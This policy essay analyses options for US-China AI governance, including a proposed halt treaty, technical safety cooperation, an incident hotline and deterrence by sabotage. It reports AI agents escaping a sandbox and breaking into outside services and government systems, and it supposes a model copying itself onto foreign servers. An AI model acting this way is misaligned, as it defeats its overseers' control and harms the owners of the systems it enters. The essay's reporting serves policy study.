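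On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first test would be whether people could still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests to tell when a model is near a threshold.

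Unlike MIRI, they warn that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding. On that view, solving alignment would not remove the need for a limit.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman had not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, wrote that the two men asked nothing of governments. Their appeal is to "every frontier lab", which could include Chinese developers, but it's hard to see how those developers would be bound without Beijing's involvement. Altman had appealed to governments in September, when he told the UN Security Council, where China has a permanent seat, that countries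 should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

Chinese and Western scientists have been more specific. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in Britain in October 2023, have produced joint statements whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines. They wrote that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about any of this. In Venice that September, they called on developers to show that their models would not cross such lines, and called for research into verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to agree on red lines that others could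 verify.

These scientists don't speak for their governments, but their views can still reach institutions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, traces China's AI safety association, CnAISDA, to the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. The limit on cyberattacks already looks hard to maintain after what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### The premise about alignment

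There is good evidence that developers have not solved alignment. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki has written that no laboratory has solved it well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He has commercial reasons to say the opposite. But he was arguing for caution, and the case for a halt of several decades depends on a stronger premise, that the problem will stay unsolved unless everyone stops.

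Experts disagree widely about the danger. According to Soares, some put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 percent, and others at 90 percent or more. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, so most gave a lower figure.

The most serious alternative to a halt is to let AI do the alignment research. Altman and Pachocki argue that researchers will need AI systems to test ideas and find mistakes, and they expect such systems to do a significant share of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If they are right, the treaty would hold back the best tool for solving the problem that justifies it. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve alignment, and that systems strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to trust. That is a good reason not to rely entirely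 on AI for alignment research, but it doesn't show that people would solve the problem without stronger AI, even in decades.

Scher and colleagues also insist that a halt must come before anyone trains a dangerous system. After that, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would require much more intrusive inspections. Models that are dangerous in cyberattacks may already exist. The draft as written would leave models like OpenAI's in use.

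### If one government is not persuaded

Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. In the earlier figures, a government that puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent values racing alone at 7.8 and joint restraint at 4. It would race even if it valued every outcome as its more worried rival did. Inspections would not change its mind, because it doubts the danger, not the other side's honesty.

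Scher and colleagues expect leaders to favor a halt once they understand the risk. They add that a halt would also reduce the dangers of war, mass unemployment and misuse, so a government could support it without believing that AI will kill everyone. But those other dangers may not seem large enough to justify the drawbacks that Scher and colleagues list, which are lost benefits from better AI, losses for industry and financial markets, and the end of the American lead. They estimate that lead at only about six months, so Washington would be giving up less than it may think. Beijing could want a halt simply because it is behind, and American officials would have reason to suspect this even if Chinese concern were sincere.

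### Cheating in secret

A halt makes cheating more tempting, because a secret project would no longer have competitors. Even a fairly small project could break the rules. A hidden stock of 1,600 H100s, worth about $50 million at the draft's prices, could reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week at full speed. The ceiling is below the level at which Scher and colleagues expect AI to be dangerous, so a breach of that size might do no harm by itself. The same chips would need two years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, during which inspectors might notice the power consumption or an employee might talk.

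They also reject schemes that rely on governments to volunteer their chips, since each would assume the other was holding some back. Intelligence agencies would search for hidden stocks by following supply chains and electricity use, and inspectors could demand access to suspicious sites. These checks might not work without exposing military and commercial secrets. Scher and colleagues admit they can't predict how well their measures would work. A leader who suspected a secret project might have to choose between tolerating it and abandoning the treaty to compete with it.

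An open breach could be even faster, because a government that seized its own monitored chips would have a working AI industry from the first day. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips, accepting a shorter warning so that people could go on using today's AI.

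### Who would hold the power

The treaty would give the United States and China authority over AI everywhere. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show its code and data to inspectors, and either the American or the Chinese inspectors could refuse permission. The draft treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Governments would track researchers as well as chips, and an authoritarian government could easily use this tracking against its critics.

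Scher and colleagues reply that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research, and that narrow powers, transparency and shared control would limit abuse. They consider the alternative worse, because if a company managed to build a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might hold more power than any government has ever had.

This reply supposes that somebody might align a superintelligence, which their main argument treats as unlikely. A government that is unsure can reasonably fear both outcomes. But the safeguards work best for the two countries that would run the treaty, because each could veto the other. In the Baruch Plan, its 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, the United States wanted to deny the Soviet Union a veto over punishments. The treaty's veto would also let either country block a lower ceiling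 after a research breakthrough, and it would not protect France if Washington and Beijing agreed.

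## The case for modest technical cooperation

Other researchers think the two governments should start with much less than a treaty. They argue that rivals should cooperate on AI safety only where sharing helps both and gives neither an edge. This rules out a halt, in which each side gives up something it values and has to watch the other closely, but it leaves a good deal to do. For example, if Chinese developers train a model to refuse requests from terrorists, Americans are safer too, even if Washington does nothing in return.

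In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) cited an evaluation that found Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-source model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. People anywhere can download such a model, so the United States has its own reasons to want Chinese developers to learn how to make refusals more reliable.

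### Talks without bargaining

In July 2026 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published a fuller proposal, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. It was written by Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, and Carl Schonander, a former American diplomat. Under their plan, technical experts from government agencies would meet regularly to share how they test models and reduce the dangers they find. Each side would act for its own reasons, not in exchange for concessions, and keep the other informed. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this approach "parallel".

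A country that adopts a measure that benefits it whatever its rival does need not estimate the rival's restraint, which avoids the problem of confidence in the assurance game. MacCarthy and Schonander see the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons this way. Biden and Xi each already wanted humans rather than AI to control nuclear decisions, so their officials had to negotiate only when and how to say so.

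The proposed agenda covers three dangers: models that help attackers break into computers, models that help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. It excludes export controls on chips and Chinese access to the strongest American models. Anthropic has let about 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, use Mythos to strengthen their defences, and it turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. The two sides could discuss how to secure open-source models, whose users can remove the safeguards. But if Washington pressed China to give up open-source models, Beijing would see the safety talks as another way to hold back its industry.

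On the eve of the Beijing summit, Scott Singer of Carnegie made a narrower case in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). He rejected any deal that traded chips for safety promises and wanted the talks to begin with how to test models for extreme risks. He thought such talks had become possible because Chinese institutions now take these risks seriously. The Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for them, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his company's.

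All three writers blame the failure in Geneva partly on the United States sending technical specialists while China sent diplomats. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who once organised a state visit by Xi, called the meeting "shambolic" in *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) because the two sides had not agreed on an agenda beforehand. Talks could easily fail this way again now that the trade teams are in charge, unless they bring people who know how to test a model.

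The Brookings proposal was slightly too cautious about what the governments would accept. The analyst Paul Triolo had suggested a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines, but MacCarthy and Schonander thought it was unrealistic to hope for one. Two months later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an incident channel, though without the red lines.

### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall and colleagues, whose co-authors include Singer, offer a way to decide what belongs in such talks. They ask four questions about any joint project:

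- Would it make the most advanced AI systems anywhere more capable?
- Would it help the rival more than it helps one's own side?
- Would it expose secrets about some other sensitive technology? A study of how AI might attack a power grid, for instance, requires detailed knowledge of the grid.
- Would it give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

They then rate four areas of safety research.

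| Area | More capable AI | Help to the rival | Other secrets | Chance to do harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

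Verification is well suited to cooperation because it tests a claim that someone has already made. Checking whether a rival trained its model on the dataset it named reveals much less than finding out what data it used, which would be espionage. Verification that involves hardware is riskier because the partners may need to know how each other's chips work.

Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting a model's weights. They are the best candidates for cooperation because they record what both sides already know. Politics can still spoil them. Bucknall and colleagues point out that countries and companies have used technical standards to favour their own products, although they consider Chinese abuse of the process uncommon.

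Cooperating on evaluations is harder, for the reasons given earlier, and joint testing may also give a rival privileged access to the model. Sharing the software that runs tests is safer than sharing the tests themselves, and Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes such software, called Inspect.

This ranking is a problem for the two think-tank proposals, because both put testing near the top of the agenda, as Bessent did in November. Singer suggests that officials could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, but should not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or the specialist knowledge of biology that developers feed into a model. This distinction is sensible but hard to maintain in conversation, since discussing how a red team works naturally leads to questions about what it found.

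The ratings are expert judgements from April 2025, a year before Mythos, and a test of hacking ability is more sensitive now. Bucknall and colleagues also deliberately assess only risks, so a project can score "minimal" on all four questions because it contains nothing of value to anyone.

### How the incident channel could work

The incident channel depends on a shared protocol, so it should be among the safer things to build. The July 2026 escape at OpenAI is a good test of how the channel might operate. *OpenAI Reveals AI Lab Escape Reached Beyond Initial Targets* (Petrarca, 2026) reports that the agents that escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, hacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs and also reached several other online services and accounts. Kervin (2026) stressed in *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem* that nobody had told them not to.

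If a Chinese company had run one of those services on servers in Shanghai, its engineers would have found a skilled, automated intruder that they could trace to the United States. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that governments may increasingly mistake such failures for hostile acts, in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

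The warning would have to start with OpenAI, because the American government would probably know nothing until the company told it. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already has testing agreements with the main American developers, should handle the technical side and the State Department should send the message. China's Foreign Ministry would receive it and pass it to the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator, which would alert the company in Shanghai. The warning would therefore involve six organisations, including the two companies. The Treasury, which now leads the talks for Washington, has no role in this design.

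OpenAI's part looks the weakest. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) describes one delay in disclosure. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Disclosure can be much faster. When agents escaped again in September, despite the security upgrades made after July, the public knew within about a week (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). That escape happened only days before Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel.

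Elmgren and Koh's definition covers only emergencies that call for a large-scale response, so the July escape probably falls below the threshold. So does the Australian case, in which an agent read non-public files and wrote new ones to an internal government server, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026). Australia responded with a forensic investigation. If the server had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have suspected an American intelligence operation.

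The definition is based on damage, but the danger of a misunderstanding depends more on whose network the agent enters. Adding a second trigger would fix this. Each government would also report when it learns that one of its country's models has entered the other's government systems or critical infrastructure, however little harm the model did. This would mean more messages, but Elmgren and Koh already want regular traffic so that officials are used to the channel before an emergency.

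**What the message would reveal.** Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, for example, a full report covers the timeline, the harm done, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the remedies and the root cause, and is due within 2 to 15 days, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Between rivals, some of these details would be far more sensitive than others.

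| Detail | Use to the receiver | What the sender gives away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Times and network addresses | Finding the agent in its own records and blocking it | Very little |
| Systems entered | Warning the owners and making repairs | Very little, if all are in the receiver's country |
| Method of entry | Closing the same hole elsewhere | A working attack technique |
| Model involved | Judging how serious the threat is | The abilities of a perhaps unreleased model |
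| Root cause | Judging whether it could happen again | Details of training and testing |

A first message could therefore contain the top two rows, a statement that nobody intended the intrusion, and a note on whether the agents were still running. It could go out within hours, before anyone knew the root cause. The rest could wait for a later meeting. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, share routine information, set the procedures for warnings and review each incident afterwards.

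If Washington warned China about an accidental intrusion by AI agents, China could block the agents, ask for their shutdown and tell its military that this was probably an accident. Whether China believed the warning would depend heavily on timing. Suppose Chinese analysts consider an accident and an attack equally likely, and Washington would send a warning after 80 percent of accidents. Before the intrusion is discovered, an attacker has little reason to send a false warning, because it would expose the operation. If attackers would still send one in 20 percent of attacks, a warning cuts the estimated probability of an attack from 50 to 20 percent, or 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8). After the discovery, an attacker has nothing to lose by claiming it was an accident. If 60 percent of attackers would do so, the probability falls only to about 43 percent. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest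 that a company's delay of several weeks would waste most of the channel's value.

Sometimes the receiver would have to act on the message as well as believe it. If a model had copied itself onto servers in China, only the Chinese authorities could remove it, and they would need enough technical detail to recognise it. The sender would then have to either reveal more than it would like or leave the copy running.

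Public statements settle few of these points. Bessent said each government would promptly report serious incidents involving its own models. The governments have left open the staffing, the threshold and, as EconoTimes noted, what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes also cited Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical fault for an attack. Bessent's wording also seems to leave out models from third countries. Lawfare had described a hypothetical case of this kind, in which China learns that another country's AI is amassing money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure.

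It is also unclear whether anyone would answer. China left the military telephone link unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023, which is one reason Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the new channel. Zhao was more encouraging in an interview published by the Institute for Security and Technology (2024), saying that China prefers private, direct contact with the other country when it is genuinely worried about escalation.

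### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Experts outside government have discussed many of these problems for years in unofficial "Track 2" talks, whose ideas governments can use or disown. Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began a dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. R. David Edelman, one of the American participants, said in *From Geneva* that the talks rest on mutual interest, not trust. The two institutions have also published three reports on terminology, which could help officials who have yet to agree on what counts as an incident.

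The dialogue's work on terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors appears in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by members of both delegations. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes that the two countries agree on guidelines for what models must refuse to do, so that criminals cannot switch to the more permissive country's models. He also proposes that they share information about people who try to misuse AI, including examples of their prompts, and set up emergency channels in case a group attacks one country and makes the other look responsible.

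Chan's Chinese colleagues broadly agree with him. Qi Haotian would take small steps on specific dangers, provided the rules don't obstruct development in poorer countries. Zheng Lefeng doubts that two countries are enough, because AI is cheap and spreads faster than any earlier strategic technology. He would use a bilateral understanding as the start of a wider system under the United Nations.

Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports Chan's measures but doubts they will be enough. Computers and biological laboratories are much harder to spot than missile silos, and he expects the measures to work only if the major powers stop using advanced technology against each other. He even urges China and Taiwan to find a settlement. That condition is too strict for some of Chan's ideas, since the United States and China have already shared some information on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs while they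 were rivals.

Technical cooperation faces more immediate difficulties. Common guidelines would do little about open-source models, because a criminal can download one and strip out its refusals. The two governments also disagree about who is malicious, and a Chinese list of suspicious users might include dissidents.

The September agreement to create a channel resembles Chan's third proposal, and his colleagues hope they helped. But experts had been suggesting an AI hotline since at least 2024, and no official has credited the dialogue with the agreement.

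### The race and the risk of leaks

Critics object that none of this slows the race. Two governments could run a perfect incident channel while each trained a model it could not control. Gilad Abiri made a milder version of the point in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What Should the China-US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?"), published in the Chinese outlet Caixin on November 24, 2026. He called the channel a good first step but noted that it works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two countries to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

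MacCarthy and Schonander reply that red lines and limits on release may come after regular contact has restored a minimum of trust. There is some reason to doubt this, because a government that shares only what it can share without losing an advantage reveals little about whether it would give one up, and the Geneva talks did not lead to anything more demanding. A better reply is that accidents will happen during the race, and a prompt explanation could stop one from becoming a military crisis. Some modest work would also help a later treaty. Inspectors cannot enforce a limit on compute without reliable ways to measure it, and joint research on those methods could start now. The main danger is that leaders would use the talks as an excuse to put off stronger measures.

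The opposite objection, reflected in Senator Blumenthal's fear of theft, is that the talks would give away too much. It applies most to the country that is ahead. The main protection is to choose topics carefully. Chan suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. Singer would have American officials work with the leading developers, who are best placed to notice when an innocent-looking detail would help a competitor, while keeping in mind that the companies have their own interests.

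These precautions can't remove the risk, because experts learn from each other's questions as well as from the answers. They can keep it small compared with what rivals already learn from published research and from using each other's models. The drawback is that a cautious government would also withhold the most useful information, such as how a model got out of its sandbox.

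## The case for relying on strength instead of agreement

Many American officials would rather depend on their country's lead in AI than on a Chinese promise. They argue that a lead protects the United States whether or not China keeps its word, because the country with better models can repair its own weak points first and is harder to attack. Other writers are just as doubtful about promises but don't expect either country to keep a safe lead. They propose that each country deter the other from trying to build a superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt.

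### Staying ahead

Trump told reporters in Ireland in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). When the heads of American AI companies urged a slowdown that month, he called their campaign a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, 2026).

Bessent has said much the same while leading the AI talks with Beijing. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). He evidently sees the talks as an addition to America's lead, so he can hold them while still racing.

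The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, has turned this outlook into advice for negotiators. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, Harding (2026) urged Trump to sell China no more of the most advanced chips, to reject any deal that weakened existing technology controls, and to doubt that guardrails nobody could verify or enforce would change China's behavior. He wanted Trump to judge the September summit by whether China had kept its earlier commitments. China had promised in May to buy American farm goods, but its soybean purchases had picked up only in the couple of weeks before he wrote.

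Harding's doubts apply with more force to AI, because a secret training run might never be detected, whereas a missing soybean shipment shows up in trade figures within weeks. But he also mentions a Boeing aircraft deal that was reportedly falling apart because China feared depending on support that Washington could later restrict. Each government has reason to think that the other will take advantage if it can't leave an arrangement. In an earlier paper, *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026), he noted that American officials had told their whole delegation to throw away anything it received or picked up in Beijing, probably for fear of espionage. He expected the truce to last while both countries kept competing under it.

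Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early and influential statement of this position in 2024. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, argues that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, and that an authoritarian government could use it for conquest abroad and total control at home. Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead because he thought a country well ahead would have room to be careful. He thought the greatest danger would come from a close race, in which each side abandoned caution for fear that the other was about to win.

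His two reasons support different policies. If the aim is military advantage, the United States should use its lead to get further ahead. If the aim is safety, it should at some point slow down, even though that would shrink its lead. Trump and Bessent have emphasised the first aim. But a lead over China would not by itself stop an American model from escaping its developers. Sam Altman, whose company had just had two such escapes, wrote in September that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness."

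### Spending the lead on safety

Dario Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger". He expects Chinese projects to take alignment risks that American companies try to avoid. If nothing went wrong, he thinks those projects could dominate democracies militarily. But he wants American companies to use their lead to slow down. They can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, according to the paraphrase in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), which criticises the argument.

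*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gives two reasons to slow AI development. The first is that since about the summer, AI systems have done more of the work of building their successors, and progress has become drastically faster. The second is the July escape of OpenAI's agents. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, agents with the same faults and greater abilities could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the danger. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones of that time.

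Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Then companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of development. Finally, those governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Meanwhile, Washington would extend the US lead over China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment and to act against smuggling. His colleague Tarun Chhabra (2025) had told the Senate that, of the factors in the gap that Washington could control, access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic hoped that democracies could secure "a commanding lead by 2028" and so avoid a neck-and-neck race. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China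 AI Competition*, an article in the ChinAI newsletter, compares the company's position to religious dogma and accuses it of ignoring contrary evidence.

In November, Amodei (2026) rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building powerful AI if it no longer believed companies could do so safely.

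*AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) instead proposes a law that would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer. The rule is meant to prevent a chain of models in which each builds the next without people understanding what is happening. The agency could also stop a training run if a model's abilities had outgrown its safeguards. Anthropic has begun a trial with a 14-day wait.

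If only some companies waited, the danger would mostly shift to the others. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, pointed out that if even one major developer refused to slow down, almost as much risk would remain. They added that the industry had not agreed on what slowing down meant and that Trump had shown no interest in requiring it.

### How long the lead is

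Estimates of the American lead in AI depend on what people measure. Scher and colleagues put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about six months in 2025. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) described the company as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. The same week, Anthropic said that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap by training on the outputs of American models without permission, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

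Neither report is strong evidence by itself. Launch-week coverage often flatters a new model, and Anthropic was asking for tighter controls on its competitors at the time. But both reports fit a lead of months better than a lead of years. Bessent's description of America in May as "the undisputed leader" doesn't specify how large the lead is.

The gap in hardware looks wider. In a November interview carried by AsiaOne, Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in chips. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best American chips they can buy under licence, because they were trying to develop their own. Few orders could mean that Chinese chips are improving, so they are weak evidence of how far behind China is. Harding also considers the United States well ahead, but he quotes analysts who give it only 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry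 that no longer lacks compute. That period ends between September 2028 and September 2029, counting from the date of his paper. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though counting methods differ.

A country can have a large lead in chips but only a small lead in models, because catching up takes fewer resources than staying ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite evidence that each further gain in ability takes more compute and data than the last, while a follower can learn from the leader's published methods and its models' outputs. The follower can also steal the leader's model. They rate the security of leading AI companies at two or three out of five, where five means a company could withstand the most determined attack by a powerful state.

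Bauschard asks what counts as a lead in AI. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematical problem while China has more AI at work in its factories and vehicles. He argues that a lead matters for security when it lets one side do something the other can't counter, such as break into weapons systems that the other side can't defend or repair. Being a few months ahead on a general test of ability may not give a country that power, or may give it for only a few months.

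### What six months would buy

If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the time the Americans gain for safety work before the Chinese catch up equals their lead, whatever speed they choose. Suppose the lead is six months. If American companies drop to half speed, Chinese companies catch up after a year. In that year the Americans make six months' worth of full-speed progress, so they gain six months for safety work. At three-quarters of full speed, the lead lasts two years, but the Americans make eighteen months' worth of progress in that time, so they still gain only six months.

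Amodei's "extra year or two" is two to four times as long. The United States could gain the remaining time only by extending its lead or getting China to slow down too.

The proposed wait would fit inside a six-month lead but use up a good part of it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) projected that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from wide ranges, and they generously assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The effect is modest because a company can keep using its older models and its human researchers while the newest model waits. Even so, by the time nearly all white-collar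 work is automated, the wait would have used up 58 to 83 percent of a six-month lead.

If Anthropic's trial 14-day wait continued throughout, it would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Delaying a single large training run by six weeks while other research carried on would gain only two or three days.

The true loss to China might be smaller, because an American slowdown would also partly slow Chinese developers who learn from American models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts Amodei's argument that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. That seems right for precautions that take weeks or a few months. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Elliot Leavy (2026) sides with Trump and rejects the slowdown altogether.

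Lifland makes the opposite criticism of Amodei. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China proved determined to race whatever happened, he too would rely on a lead, resuming development as slowly as possible without losing the race. He and Amodei differ mainly over how much time alignment needs, which nobody can reliably measure.

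### Would winning the race bring dominance?

*Against racing to AGI*, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum published in July 2025, challenges the idea that racing benefits even the country that wins. By racing they mean developing AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. Countries that race prioritize avoiding restraints on themselves and slowing their rivals. Amodei accepts slowing rivals but rejects avoiding restraints, so their criticism only partly applies to him.

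They doubt that any single advance in AI will let a country dominate a rival one step behind. If AI ability were measured in levels, a country at level 30 might overpower a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military strength also depends on factories that can make drones and other weapons in large numbers, and a better model doesn't supply those factories overnight.

One reply is that AI might begin to improve itself so fast that a six-month gap becomes enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such fast, careless progress would also make it less likely that anyone stayed in control, and a government that had lost control of its AI would not dominate anyone. This is a good argument against rushing towards rapid self-improvement, but it is less reassuring for a government that believes its rival is rushing towards it and might succeed.

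In the payoffs described earlier, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the value of a joint race to 1. They then reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as joint restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. With these figures, however, racing is never worse than restraint. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. The two are equal only when *p* is 1, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back should still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to trust only the order of the payoffs, not their size, but the order alone gives the same result.

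Their case is stronger where they argue that one country's choice changes the other's. Suppose China would hold back with probability 0.7 if the United States did, and 0.2 if it raced. Restraint is worth 3 × 0.7, or 2.1, and racing is worth 1 + 2 × 0.2, or 1.4. If the United States races because it expects China to race, it can make China more likely to do so.

A supporter of American primacy would reply that China's plans don't depend on Washington's. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that neither country was yet racing to AGI, because governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were free to download. That judgment is now harder to defend for the United States, where the president and the treasury secretary speak openly of winning and the government has applied export controls to American models as well as chips.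 Whether China is racing is a separate question, and it matters more to the argument than the exact length of the lead.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different use of strength in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" that discouraged nuclear war. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise it, the restraint works in these steps:

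1. Each government believes that a rival's superintelligence could end its independence, either because the rival would use it to dominate everyone or because the rival would lose control of it.
2. Each therefore has reason to stop such a project before it succeeds, and sabotage is cheaper and more likely to work than trying to win the race.
3. It can begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.
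4. Each government knows that the other reasons in the same way, so it expects any bid for superintelligence to fail and perhaps to start a war.
5. Neither makes the attempt, although neither has signed anything.

Deterring a rival from building superintelligence depends on acting before the rival finishes, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. A government that notices too late has lost its chance to stop the project. Each side therefore has to know roughly where the other trains its largest models and be able to tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary development. Each must also see that the other could disrupt its own project, and know what the other would treat as going too far.

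Some illustrative figures show how demanding this is. Suppose a government values joint restraint at 4, a successful bid at 10 and a sabotaged bid at −2. If *s* is the chance that the rival stops the bid, the bid's expected value is 10(1 − *s*) − 2*s*, or 10 − 12*s*, which is less than 4 only if *s* is above one half. Now suppose the rival has an 80 percent chance of noticing the project in time, an 80 percent chance of being willing to act if it notices, and a 75 percent chance of succeeding if it acts. The rival then has only a 48 percent chance of stopping the bid, so the threat narrowly fails to deter the government even though each step is likely.

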